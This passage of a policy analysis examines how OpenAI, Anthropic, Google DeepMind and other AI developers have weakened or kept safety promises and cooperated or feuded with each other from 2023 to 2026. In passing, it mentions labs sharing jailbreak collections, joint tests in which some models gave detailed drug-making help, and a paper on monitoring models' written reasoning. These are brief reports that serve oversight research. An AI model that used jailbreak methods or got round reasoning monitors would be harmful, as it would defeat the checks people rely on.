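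OpenAI's leaders had accepted much of the prediction that developers become less willing to cooperate when they believe AGI is near, but promised to be an exception. Such a promise would greatly improve safety in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where the leader reduces safety only to stay ahead of the second-place team. If that team drops out, the leader can take every safety precaution. If a third team is just behind the second, the leader would still take fewer precautions, so one company's promise achieves less when there are several close competitors.

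The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it believed advocacy alone would not be enough. A company organised to lead seems unlikely to prepare to give way to a rival. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research over time for safety and security reasons, while sharing more of its work on safety and standards, so its later secrecy about methods does not in itself break a promise.

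### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI repeated the promise in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which lists it beside a cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives sound. The promise also had some legal weight then. Under the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm, the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", according to a letter from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and outside advocates.

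The restructuring of October 2025 ended that arrangement and the cap. OpenAI's first plan for the new company did not mention the Charter, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, insisted on it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company must publish the Charter, which describes "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general made using these principles a condition of not objecting to the restructuring.

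Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. But the campaign pointed out that the promise would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

On 26 April 2026 Altman published the five principles that now guide OpenAI's work, and they do not include the Charter's promise to rivals. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". That goes further than the evidence, because Altman did not withdraw the Charter and OpenAI kept it on its website. Altman wrote in the same post that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he gave no reason for leaving out the promise, which was the most demanding OpenAI had ever made to a rival.

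The closest replacement is OpenAI's passage about working with "other AGI efforts" before going further. This is closer to a joint pause than to giving up, because OpenAI would remain a competitor. The passage also doesn't specify when the commitment would take effect, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the Charter's promise and to explain what it had done to prepare. The promise is still in the Charter, but there is no published procedure for keeping it.

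OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition. It came closest to acting on its promise in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman discussed a merger with Anthropic. But they were trying to resolve a leadership crisis, and there is no sign that they thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

### Why OpenAI could avoid applying it

OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". Anthropic, its closest rival, is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff in April 2026 that Anthropic's story rested on the idea of a small elite controlling AI. If OpenAI shares that view, it can refuse to help Anthropic without breaking its promise.

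The timing is equally open to argument. In January 2026, Amodei forecast that AI might be one to two years from building its successors without human help. That could satisfy the two-year trigger if OpenAI believed the forecast and treated that milestone as AGI. But the promise covers only a project that comes close "before we do", so if Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can meet the condition. It is also unclear what should happen when two companies are equally close and each has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

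In 2018, stopping would have meant OpenAI giving up a research programme. By the third quarter of 2026, it would have put revenue of $10 billion a quarter at risk while OpenAI still had to pay for chips and data centres. The non-profit that controls OpenAI would lose too. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September, and it will receive more shares if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this bonus gives the non-profit a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

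The restructuring agreements could give the promise some force. On "safety and security issues", the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If giving way to a safer rival counts as such an issue, the directors could not refuse in order to protect the share price. But OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. Also, when Not For Private Gain reviewed the boards in September, all but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board.

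The same review describes a smaller test of whether the non-profit will slow the business down. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had met no resistance. This is evidence of restraint, although delaying a release is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the race and does not directly help any rival.

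### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI also made a promise about AGI to its largest investor, Microsoft. When Microsoft began investing in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology except for AGI, which OpenAI reserved for its non-profit to govern. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. Under this clause, OpenAI could keep AGI off the market if that was best for humanity.

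It also gave both companies a financial interest in how AGI was defined. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue until it reached AGI. If that revenue were $10 billion a quarter, announcing AGI one quarter earlier would save OpenAI $2 billion. The announcement would then have been partly a move in a contract dispute, which would make it poor evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed.

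OpenAI and Microsoft dismantled the AGI clause in steps. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and extended Microsoft's rights to cover models built after it. On 27 February 2026 they announced that the definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later, a day after Altman published his principles, they announced new terms. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Willison (2026), who traced the terms through the companies' statements, took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

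Commercial motives explain this well. Investors can value a company more easily if its payments don't depend on the meaning of a disputed word, and by June OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The new terms are harder to reconcile with a belief that AGI will soon give its owner a decisive advantage, because a company sure of that would be reluctant to license its models to another large technology company through 2032. OpenAI may have accepted the risk because it needed money and computing power to reach AGI at all, but in that case it must have preferred sharing the advantage to missing out on it.

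### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Developers wrote the first ones as rules for their own conduct, then added exceptions for what rivals might do.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* introduced an exception in April 2025. If a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

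The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once an equally dangerous model is available without it. If anyone can use a rival's model to help make a biological weapon, blocking the same request in ChatGPT protects few people. But the argument depends on what a company compares itself with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes comparing a model with competitors' models from comparing it with the company's own previous model or with the state of the world at an earlier date.

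The choice of baseline matters when several companies use the same exception. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 4 percent yearly chance of severe harm, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each company can reasonably call its own addition small, but if four of them do it, the risk rises to 6 percent. A comparison with the world before the first release would show the full 6 percent.

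Critics thought competition was the real reason for the change. "What really governs their decisions is competitive pressure", the AI researcher Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said a race to the bottom was speeding up. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, was glad overall that it had updated the framework, but complained that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping a requirement to test customised versions of its models.

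Marcus's conclusion goes further than the text he was criticising supports. OpenAI promised to announce each adjustment and to stay more protective than its rivals, and a company that only wanted permission to match them would not have promised either. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions.

Google DeepMind's policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, contains a broader form of OpenAI's exception. The framework, now in version 3.1, covers models whose ability to do AI research could make other risks worse. In the February 2025 version, Google recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do little good unless other developers used them too. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's exception applies after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Google's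 wording lets it decline to adopt measures because rivals haven't adopted similar ones.

New laws have made some written promises enforceable, which gives companies a reason to promise less in them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European rules, and it risks penalties in California if it breaks that policy. The new policy describes the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach. But Not For Private Gain calls the new policy a watered-down version of the older one and notes that it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger.

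That older commitment has had some effect. When the model Astra approached the Critical level in hacking ability in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, and the pause did not depend on a rival acting first.

### Anthropic's pledge to stop alone

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to stop training more capable models if it could not keep the risks under control. In October 2024 it added an exception under which it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI adopted a very similar exception six months later.

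In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt even if rivals did not, saying that less cautious developers would dominate if it did. The new policy promises a delay only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Axios described the change as part of a general loosening of safeguards as rivalry grew. Coxon later blamed Anthropic's racing on the same distrust of other developers.

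Anthropic's argument is sound but incomplete. It matches Fudenberg and Koh's result for a company level with a rival that never slows down. But Anthropic already had rivals it considered less cautious when it made the pledge in 2023, so those rivals alone cannot explain why it dropped the pledge in 2026. Something else must have changed: how close the race was, how soon Anthropic expected powerful AI, or how much it would lose by stopping.

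The new condition also limits how long a delay can last. If Anthropic is three months ahead and stops, a rival working at full speed will catch up within about three months, and the commitment lapses before then. If a danger took a year to fix, the commitment would end before the fix was ready.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if rivals verifiably did the same. This was a forecast, which is weaker than a commitment, and it came before the firmer commitments Anthropic made that September and November. Still, it is close to the position of a company in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company prefers a joint slowdown but needs proof that the others have joined.

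OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's policies would work well together if Anthropic were far ahead, because Anthropic would delay development and OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. But neither promise clearly applies when the two companies are equally advanced and cannot check on each other, which is when the patent-race models predict the most intense competition.

### Nearer AGI or larger revenue

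Developers weakened their promises to act alone while AI grew more capable and they began to expect AGI sooner. This fits the hypothesis that believing AGI is near makes developers less willing to cooperate. But their finances changed just as quickly, which could also explain the weaker promises.

| Change | Recent sign that AGI was near | Business at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exception for rivals, April 2025 | In January, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI | Reported valuation of $340 billion in January, up from $157 billion three months earlier |
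| Microsoft gains rights to models built after AGI, October 2025 | OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern within a year | Valuation of about $500 billion |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to halt alone, February 2026 | In January, Amodei gave his forecast of one to two years | Anthropic raised $30 billion that month |
| OpenAI's new principles and the end of the AGI clause, April 2026 | Anthropic announced Mythos that month | Investors had put $122 billion into OpenAI in March |

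Each change came after both a sign that AGI was near and a large rise in what the company had to lose, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. The content of the changes is slightly more informative. The end of the AGI clause looks mainly commercial, since it made OpenAI's payments predictable and gave up part of what a decisive winner would want to keep. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge fits the nearness hypothesis better, because the fear that a reckless rival will dominate makes most sense if the leader in AI gains lasting power. OpenAI's exception for rivals fits neither hypothesis especially well, because its stated reasoning would apply to any dangerous product a competitor was already selling, even if AGI were 50 years away.

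The companies still left room for some kinds of cooperation. Altman's principles allow for periods of joint work on safety, and Anthropic's June statement raises the possibility of a joint slowdown. These positions are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the nearness hypothesis, in which developers who expect AGI to arrive soon lose all interest in cooperating. However, neither company has to give up anything until its rivals act.

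## Cooperation and hostility between developers, 2023 to June 2026

How developers treat rivals is better evidence of their willingness to cooperate than what they promise. The table lists 16 acts between March 2023 and April 2026. The last column gives events that came shortly before each act and may or may not have caused it.

| Date | Act | Form | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training methods | Secrecy | Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January; Google was preparing a chatbot |
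| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum | Cooperation: industry body | All four made voluntary safety commitments at the White House five days earlier |
| 29 February 2024 | Elon Musk, head of xAI, sues OpenAI | Hostility: lawsuit | Press reports of an OpenAI breakthrough in November; xAI began raising money in December |
| 28 March 2025 | Forum members agree to share warnings | Cooperation: security information | A year of work by the companies' experts and lawyers |
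| June 2025 | Anthropic cuts off Windsurf, a maker of coding tools | Hostility: access | Reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf |
| June and July 2025 | Meta hires researchers away from OpenAI and other rivals | Hostility: staff | Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed users in April |
| 15 July 2025 | Researchers from several developers publish a paper on monitoring AI reasoning | Cooperation: safety research | Models that reason in writing had become common |
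| 1 August 2025 | Anthropic cuts off OpenAI | Hostility: access | OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5 |
| August 2025 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI helps to fund a political group that opposes state AI laws | Hostility: political spending | The US Senate rejected a ban on such laws in July |
| 27 August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of each other's models | Cooperation: joint testing | OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August |
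| 4 February 2026 | Anthropic releases advertisements mocking ads in chatbots | Hostility: advertising | OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic gives $20 million to a group that supports AI rules | Hostility: political spending | Brockman's group campaigned against a supporter of such rules; Anthropic raised $30 billion |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI agrees to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks | Hostility: taking a rival's place | The Pentagon broke with Anthropic hours earlier |
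| By 6 April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share data on the copying of their models | Cooperation: security information | All three complained of copying in February |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic opens its unreleased Mythos model to selected companies | Cooperation: access | Anthropic saw how well Mythos could hack; the press reported on the model in March |
| 12 April 2026 | OpenAI's revenue chief accuses Anthropic of inflating its sales | Hostility: accusation | Anthropic announced Mythos; OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round; Anthropic's stated revenue passed OpenAI's |

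Developers did not agree to delay more capable models together in any of these cases. All six cooperative acts were of kinds that require developers to give up less, although Anthropic probably lost a good deal of revenue by restricting Mythos.

### Warnings, joint tests and a restricted model

The director of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and testing, less than Anthropic alone took in every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

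Under the 2025 agreement, members can warn each other about flaws in their models, attempts to break into models, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make weapons or to act autonomously, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The flaws include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Warnings about capabilities are the most sensitive, because a developer that tells rivals its model has become more autonomous also reveals its progress.

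In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and announced plans to try sharing with frontier companies outside the Forum. It did not give the number of warnings or name the companies that sent them, so members may be sharing jailbreaks freely while revealing very little about capabilities. Still, this sharing grew as leaders came to expect AGI sooner, which counts against the idea that such expectations end every kind of cooperation.

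Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the three companies were also using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers without permission. Meserole argues that the copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards, which gives the three companies a safety reason to work together. They also have a financial reason. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) reports that US officials estimate copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profits every year. The commercial hypothesis predicts this kind of cooperation.

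The joint tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025 carried more risk of embarrassment. Each company switched off some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time in tests for invented facts, and that they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found o3 the most robust of the models. But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

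The companies limited the risk by testing only models that were already on sale. By the time they published the results, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 and could say it had since improved on several of the faults. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of antitrust law may have deterred the companies from testing unreleased models. A wish to hide progress towards AGI would also explain the limit.

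Antitrust law may also help explain why the companies shared warnings but never agreed to slow down. Felstead notes that US law exempts sharing information on cyber threats from antitrust rules, but not an agreement to pause development. Federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies less certain about the legality of cooperation that falls between the two. The lack of a joint slowdown is therefore weaker evidence that they were unwilling to cooperate than it would be if the law clearly allowed one.

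Developers give up even less for joint safety papers than for joint tests. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They urged developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning and spot bad intentions in it. Following this advice could require a developer to give up training methods that improve a model but make its reasoning harder to read. The paper did not commit any company to following the advice.

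Researchers from Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, also worked with members of a research programme run by Anthropic. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between competing principles, and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. OpenAI, Google and xAI were not partners in the work.

Anthropic gave up more in Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos from general sale and let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners (including Google, Microsoft and Amazon) and more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws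 and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon build their own models, so Anthropic was giving competitors early access to its best model. However, Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and all three companies sell Claude to their cloud customers. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was not a launch partner. It had started its own programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months earlier.

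Anthropic's stated reason for the project was the model's ability to hack, which fits the shared-danger hypothesis. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes Altman as saying of Anthropic, "It is clearly incredible marketing to say, 'We have built a bomb'". The 10,000 flaws suggest that the danger was real, though publicizing a real danger can also be good marketing. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to sell such a large model widely. OpenAI's Denise Dresser wrote in her April memo that a shortage was already "showing up in the product", according to The Indian Panorama's *AI market is ours*, but she had an incentive to say so because she works for a competitor.

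Anthropic's later conduct somewhat supports both the safety and computing explanations. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. Anthropic may have been waiting for the safeguards, but it also had time to find more chips.

### Cut-offs, campaigns and the Pentagon contract

Anthropic twice cut off a customer's access to Claude when OpenAI stood to gain from that access. It cut off Windsurf in June 2025 and OpenAI itself two months later. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tool in the run-up to GPT-5. Crouse (2025) explains in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that it had only been comparing models, and that this was standard in the industry.

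Anthropic and OpenAI kept cooperating on safety during a public quarrel about products. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for comparisons and safety tests. The two companies had just finished testing each other's models, and they published the results less than four weeks later.

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have also funded opposing political campaigns. In August 2025, Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on US elections) that launched with more than $100 million. It wants a light national standard instead of separate state AI laws, and it later campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a frontier AI safety law. Anthropic then gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

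Brockman gave the money personally, so OpenAI can say it did not take part. All three hypotheses can explain the spending. Rules cost money to follow, and large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. A developer that expects AGI soon would want friendly politicians in office when AGI arrives. Anthropic also supported rules that would bind itself, which a company that sincerely feared disaster would do.

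The dispute over advertising is easier to explain. In February 2026, Anthropic released four commercials, two of them for the Super Bowl, that said "Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude." OpenAI had recently started testing ads in ChatGPT (Lichtenberg, 2026). Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest", described Anthropic as "authoritarian" and said it sold "an expensive product to rich people". OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote that the real betrayal was "control" (Ars Technica, *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads*, 2026).

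Their replies resemble what Altman later wrote about the "ring of power", although the argument started with a commercial about ads. OpenAI's leaders may really think that Anthropic wants too much control over AI. If so, they already thought this before the Super Bowl, and the commercials only prompted them to say it.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had higher stakes. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In response, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios reports that OpenAI claimed to share many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left wide room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and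 sloppy", and OpenAI renegotiated it to add limits on surveillance.

This is the clearest case in the record of one developer refusing something on principle and another stepping in. A company might hesitate to refuse alone after seeing that the Pentagon still got its models and Anthropic lost the business. But Anthropic also gained from its refusal, because Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts. When Anthropic sued the government in March, dozens of employees at its rivals OpenAI and Google signed a court brief supporting it, so a company's conduct can differ from what some of its staff want.

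The fight over revenue figures in April was partly aimed at OpenAI's own employees. Dresser's memo was meant to reassure staff whom Anthropic's growth had demoralised, according to two people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI also complained about the figures to investors. Most of the memo was about selling more products to each customer to become "harder to replace", according to The Decoder.

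The companies continued to compete for customers in May, when Anthropic put separate limits on its subscribers' use of outside AI agents. OpenAI courted those users for its own coding tool, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes. The two companies then raced to go public. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for a share sale, and OpenAI followed a week later. Reuters found that executives had pressed their bankers for news of the other company's plans, and that some banks had to set up internal barriers to stop leaks.

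### Secrecy, testing time and launch dates

A company can also become less cooperative by publishing later or testing less, which is harder for outsiders to notice than a public quarrel. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic. The report relied on interviews with current and former researchers, who said the aim was to protect Google's competitive position. Nobody appears to have measured how long such papers waited before and after the policy, so the size of the change is unknown.

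A former researcher also told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile act. Someone close to the company denied that DeepMind blocked papers on security flaws. If the researcher was right, DeepMind shared less safety research to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI.

The same newspaper interviewed eight people about OpenAI's safety tests and reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, whereas some had less than a week with o3 in 2025. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which could explain part of the difference. The comparison covers only two models, and the people who complained may have had less time than others. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI was hurrying to win customers or to reach AGI, because a company would hurry in the same way for either goal.

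The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, covers more companies. The researchers check 100 items that a developer could disclose, such as the sources of its training data and the results of its safety tests, and give it a point for each item it discloses. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025.

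Changes in method explain part of this rise and fall. In 2024 the researchers let companies supply information that had not been public before, and in 2025 they changed many of the items and some of the companies they assessed. Developers also have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with rivals. For example, a developer that describes its training data in detail may make it easier for authors to sue it for copyright infringement.

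Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa." Reuters traces this habit of timing releases against each other to late 2022, when Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and ordered staff to rush out a competing one, ChatGPT, which launched two weeks later.

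OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day at least three times between March 2023 and June 2026, on 14 March 2023, 5 August 2025 and 5 February 2026. Chance could account for much of what looks like deliberate competition. If each company made 12 notable launches a year, at random over 250 working days, their launches would coincide about 0.6 times a year (12 × 12/250), or roughly twice over the whole period. The February 2026 launches are harder to put down to chance because they came only minutes apart.

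Reuters' account of ChatGPT is better evidence than any count of dates, because four people described what Altman ordered and why. OpenAI hurried because a rival was about to launch a product. The model behind ChatGPT closely resembled ones that OpenAI already offered to software developers, so it was not a jump in capability.

### What came before the hostile acts

Sixteen acts are too few for a meaningful statistical test, and reporters' interests determined which acts became public. For example, Fortune (2026) mentions that Altman and Amodei refused to shake hands onstage, while the warnings that pass through the Forum each month are confidential. Quarrels are therefore much more likely to be recorded than private help. Eight of the ten hostile or secretive acts date from June 2025 or later, but press coverage of AI companies also grew in those years.

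Timing is hard to interpret even for the acts we know about, because AI companies announce new models and funding so often. Suppose they launched a notable model every three weeks on average and announced a large investment every six weeks on average, both at random times. A random date would then have a 76 percent chance of falling within 30 days after a launch, a 51 percent chance of falling within 30 days after an investment and a 39 percent chance of both, so the timing of almost any quarrel would fit at least one hypothesis.

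People also disagree about what counts as a jump in capability. Anthropic described Mythos as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, while Meserole told Congress that it was close to the existing trend. Early in 2025, forecasters predicted that the best models would score 87 percent on a well-known programming test by early 2026, and Mythos scored 93 percent. If Meserole is right, a developer that followed the trend had little reason to change its AGI forecast in April 2026, so something else must explain that month's quarrels.

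The companies' actions and statements are more informative than the dates. Two cases fit the commercial hypothesis well. Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign attacked OpenAI's new source of income just as OpenAI was introducing it. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) describes the campaign as part of a contest to sell AI agents. Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude days before a product launch, but exempted safety tests. If Anthropic had mainly feared OpenAI's progress towards AGI, it would have had more reason to stop those tests too, because comparing models shows a rival how far behind it is.

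Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI fits the nearness hypothesis better, because it was about who would control AGI. He argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore not covered by OpenAI's licence to Microsoft, and he pointed to reports of a more powerful system inside OpenAI. However, he sued almost a year after GPT-4 came out, and by then he had a competing company that needed investors.

Meta's 2025 hiring campaign also fits the nearness hypothesis. Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of as much as $100 million. In a memo that June, Mark Zuckerberg told employees that superintelligence was coming into sight, and he set up a new laboratory to build it. Meta made its money from advertising and gave its best models away, so it had few AI sales to protect. But a company might also bid for scarce engineers because its product had disappointed, as Llama 4 had. The size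 of the reported offers is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the hiring itself, because a $100 million bonus makes most sense if the company expects an enormous return.

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 fits both hypotheses equally well. In its technical report, OpenAI said it left out the model's size and training methods because of the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. He also said that publishing how AI works made no sense if one believed, as OpenAI did, that AGI would become extremely powerful. A rival that learned how to build GPT-4 could have taken both OpenAI's customers and its lead towards AGI, so OpenAI had reason to keep the details secret whichever it wanted to protect.

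## Comparing developers that differ in belief and in revenue

Most of the recorded acts between 2023 and April 2026 involved OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies expect AGI soon and depend on selling AI for revenue, so their conduct can't show whether belief or revenue makes them rivals. Other developers combine the two differently, so comparing them can help show whether developers behave alike when they share the belief or when they have similar revenue at stake. The first pattern would suggest that the belief causes the rivalry, and the second that money does.

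### Placing seven developers

In the table below, a developer counts as a believer if its leaders expect AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and have built the company's plans around it. The columns separate developers by how much revenue they would lose if a rival's models became clearly better than theirs.

| | Much revenue at stake | Little revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|
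| Believes in AGI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Safe Superintelligence (SSI), DeepSeek, Meta |
| Makes little of AGI | Mistral | No frontier developer |

Google DeepMind is the hardest developer to classify. Its parent company earns so much from search that it could pay for AI research without selling AI products. But chatbots compete with search, so Google may have more to lose from falling behind than OpenAI does. Other income helps a company afford a delay, but it doesn't necessarily make the delay more attractive. Meta's income is safer than Google's, because people don't leave Instagram when another company releases a better chatbot.

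The last cell is empty, probably because few people would spend billions on training models if they expected neither AGI nor sales. The closest example is the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its models with their training data and code, but its models are well behind the frontier.

The other five developers differ from one another in their conduct much more than OpenAI and Anthropic do. In the next table, "the Forum" is the Frontier Model Forum, and "the EU code" is a voluntary 2025 code of practice that helps developers comply with European AI law.

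| Developer | What it releases | Safety bodies | Dealings with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | No model, product or paper | Not in the Forum | Turned down buyers; no public quarrels |
| DeepSeek | Model weights and research papers, but not training data | Signed Chinese industry commitments in December 2024; not in the Forum | OpenAI accuses it of training on ChatGPT's answers |
| Google DeepMind | Papers, some after a delay; smaller Gemma models, but not the weights of Gemini | Forum founder; signed the EU code | Its parent owns shares in Anthropic and SSI |
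| Meta | Llama weights until 2025; its newer Muse Spark is closed | Forum member; refused the EU code | Hires rivals' researchers at very high pay |
| Mistral | Weights of some models; sells access to others | Signed the EU code; not in the Forum | Sells its models through Microsoft |

### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two others in June 2024. SSI has since raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). One of its investors said it would launch a model in August 2026, but none had appeared by 25 November.

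There is good evidence that SSI's leaders mean what they say about superintelligence. When larger companies tried to buy SSI in 2025, Sutskever told staff and investors that it was "focused on seeing our work through" (SSI, 2025). Meta, one of the would-be buyers, instead hired SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

SSI is also more secretive than any company with a product. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why people need so much less experience to learn than AI models do. Sutskever said he had opinions, but that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail". When NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI in July, it mentioned its "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". SSI has no customers, so fear of losing them can't explain this secrecy.

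Money might still explain SSI's secrecy, because a company can be under commercial pressure before it sells anything. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025, and nearly all of that value must lie in ideas that nobody else has. Sutskever told Patel that AI now has more companies than ideas "by quite a bit", which makes a new idea worth hiding from rivals with more computing power. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports estimates that some investors are pressing him to show progress towards a product.

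Sutskever told Patel that an AI able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was probably five to 20 years away. SSI is therefore a clear case of belief in superintelligence, but a weaker case of belief that it is near. Sutskever also favoured secrecy before SSI existed. He told Musk in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AI, and he defended its silence about GPT-4 in 2023. He has favoured secrecy both with and without a product, which suggests that secrecy depends less on whether a company has a product and more on its founder.

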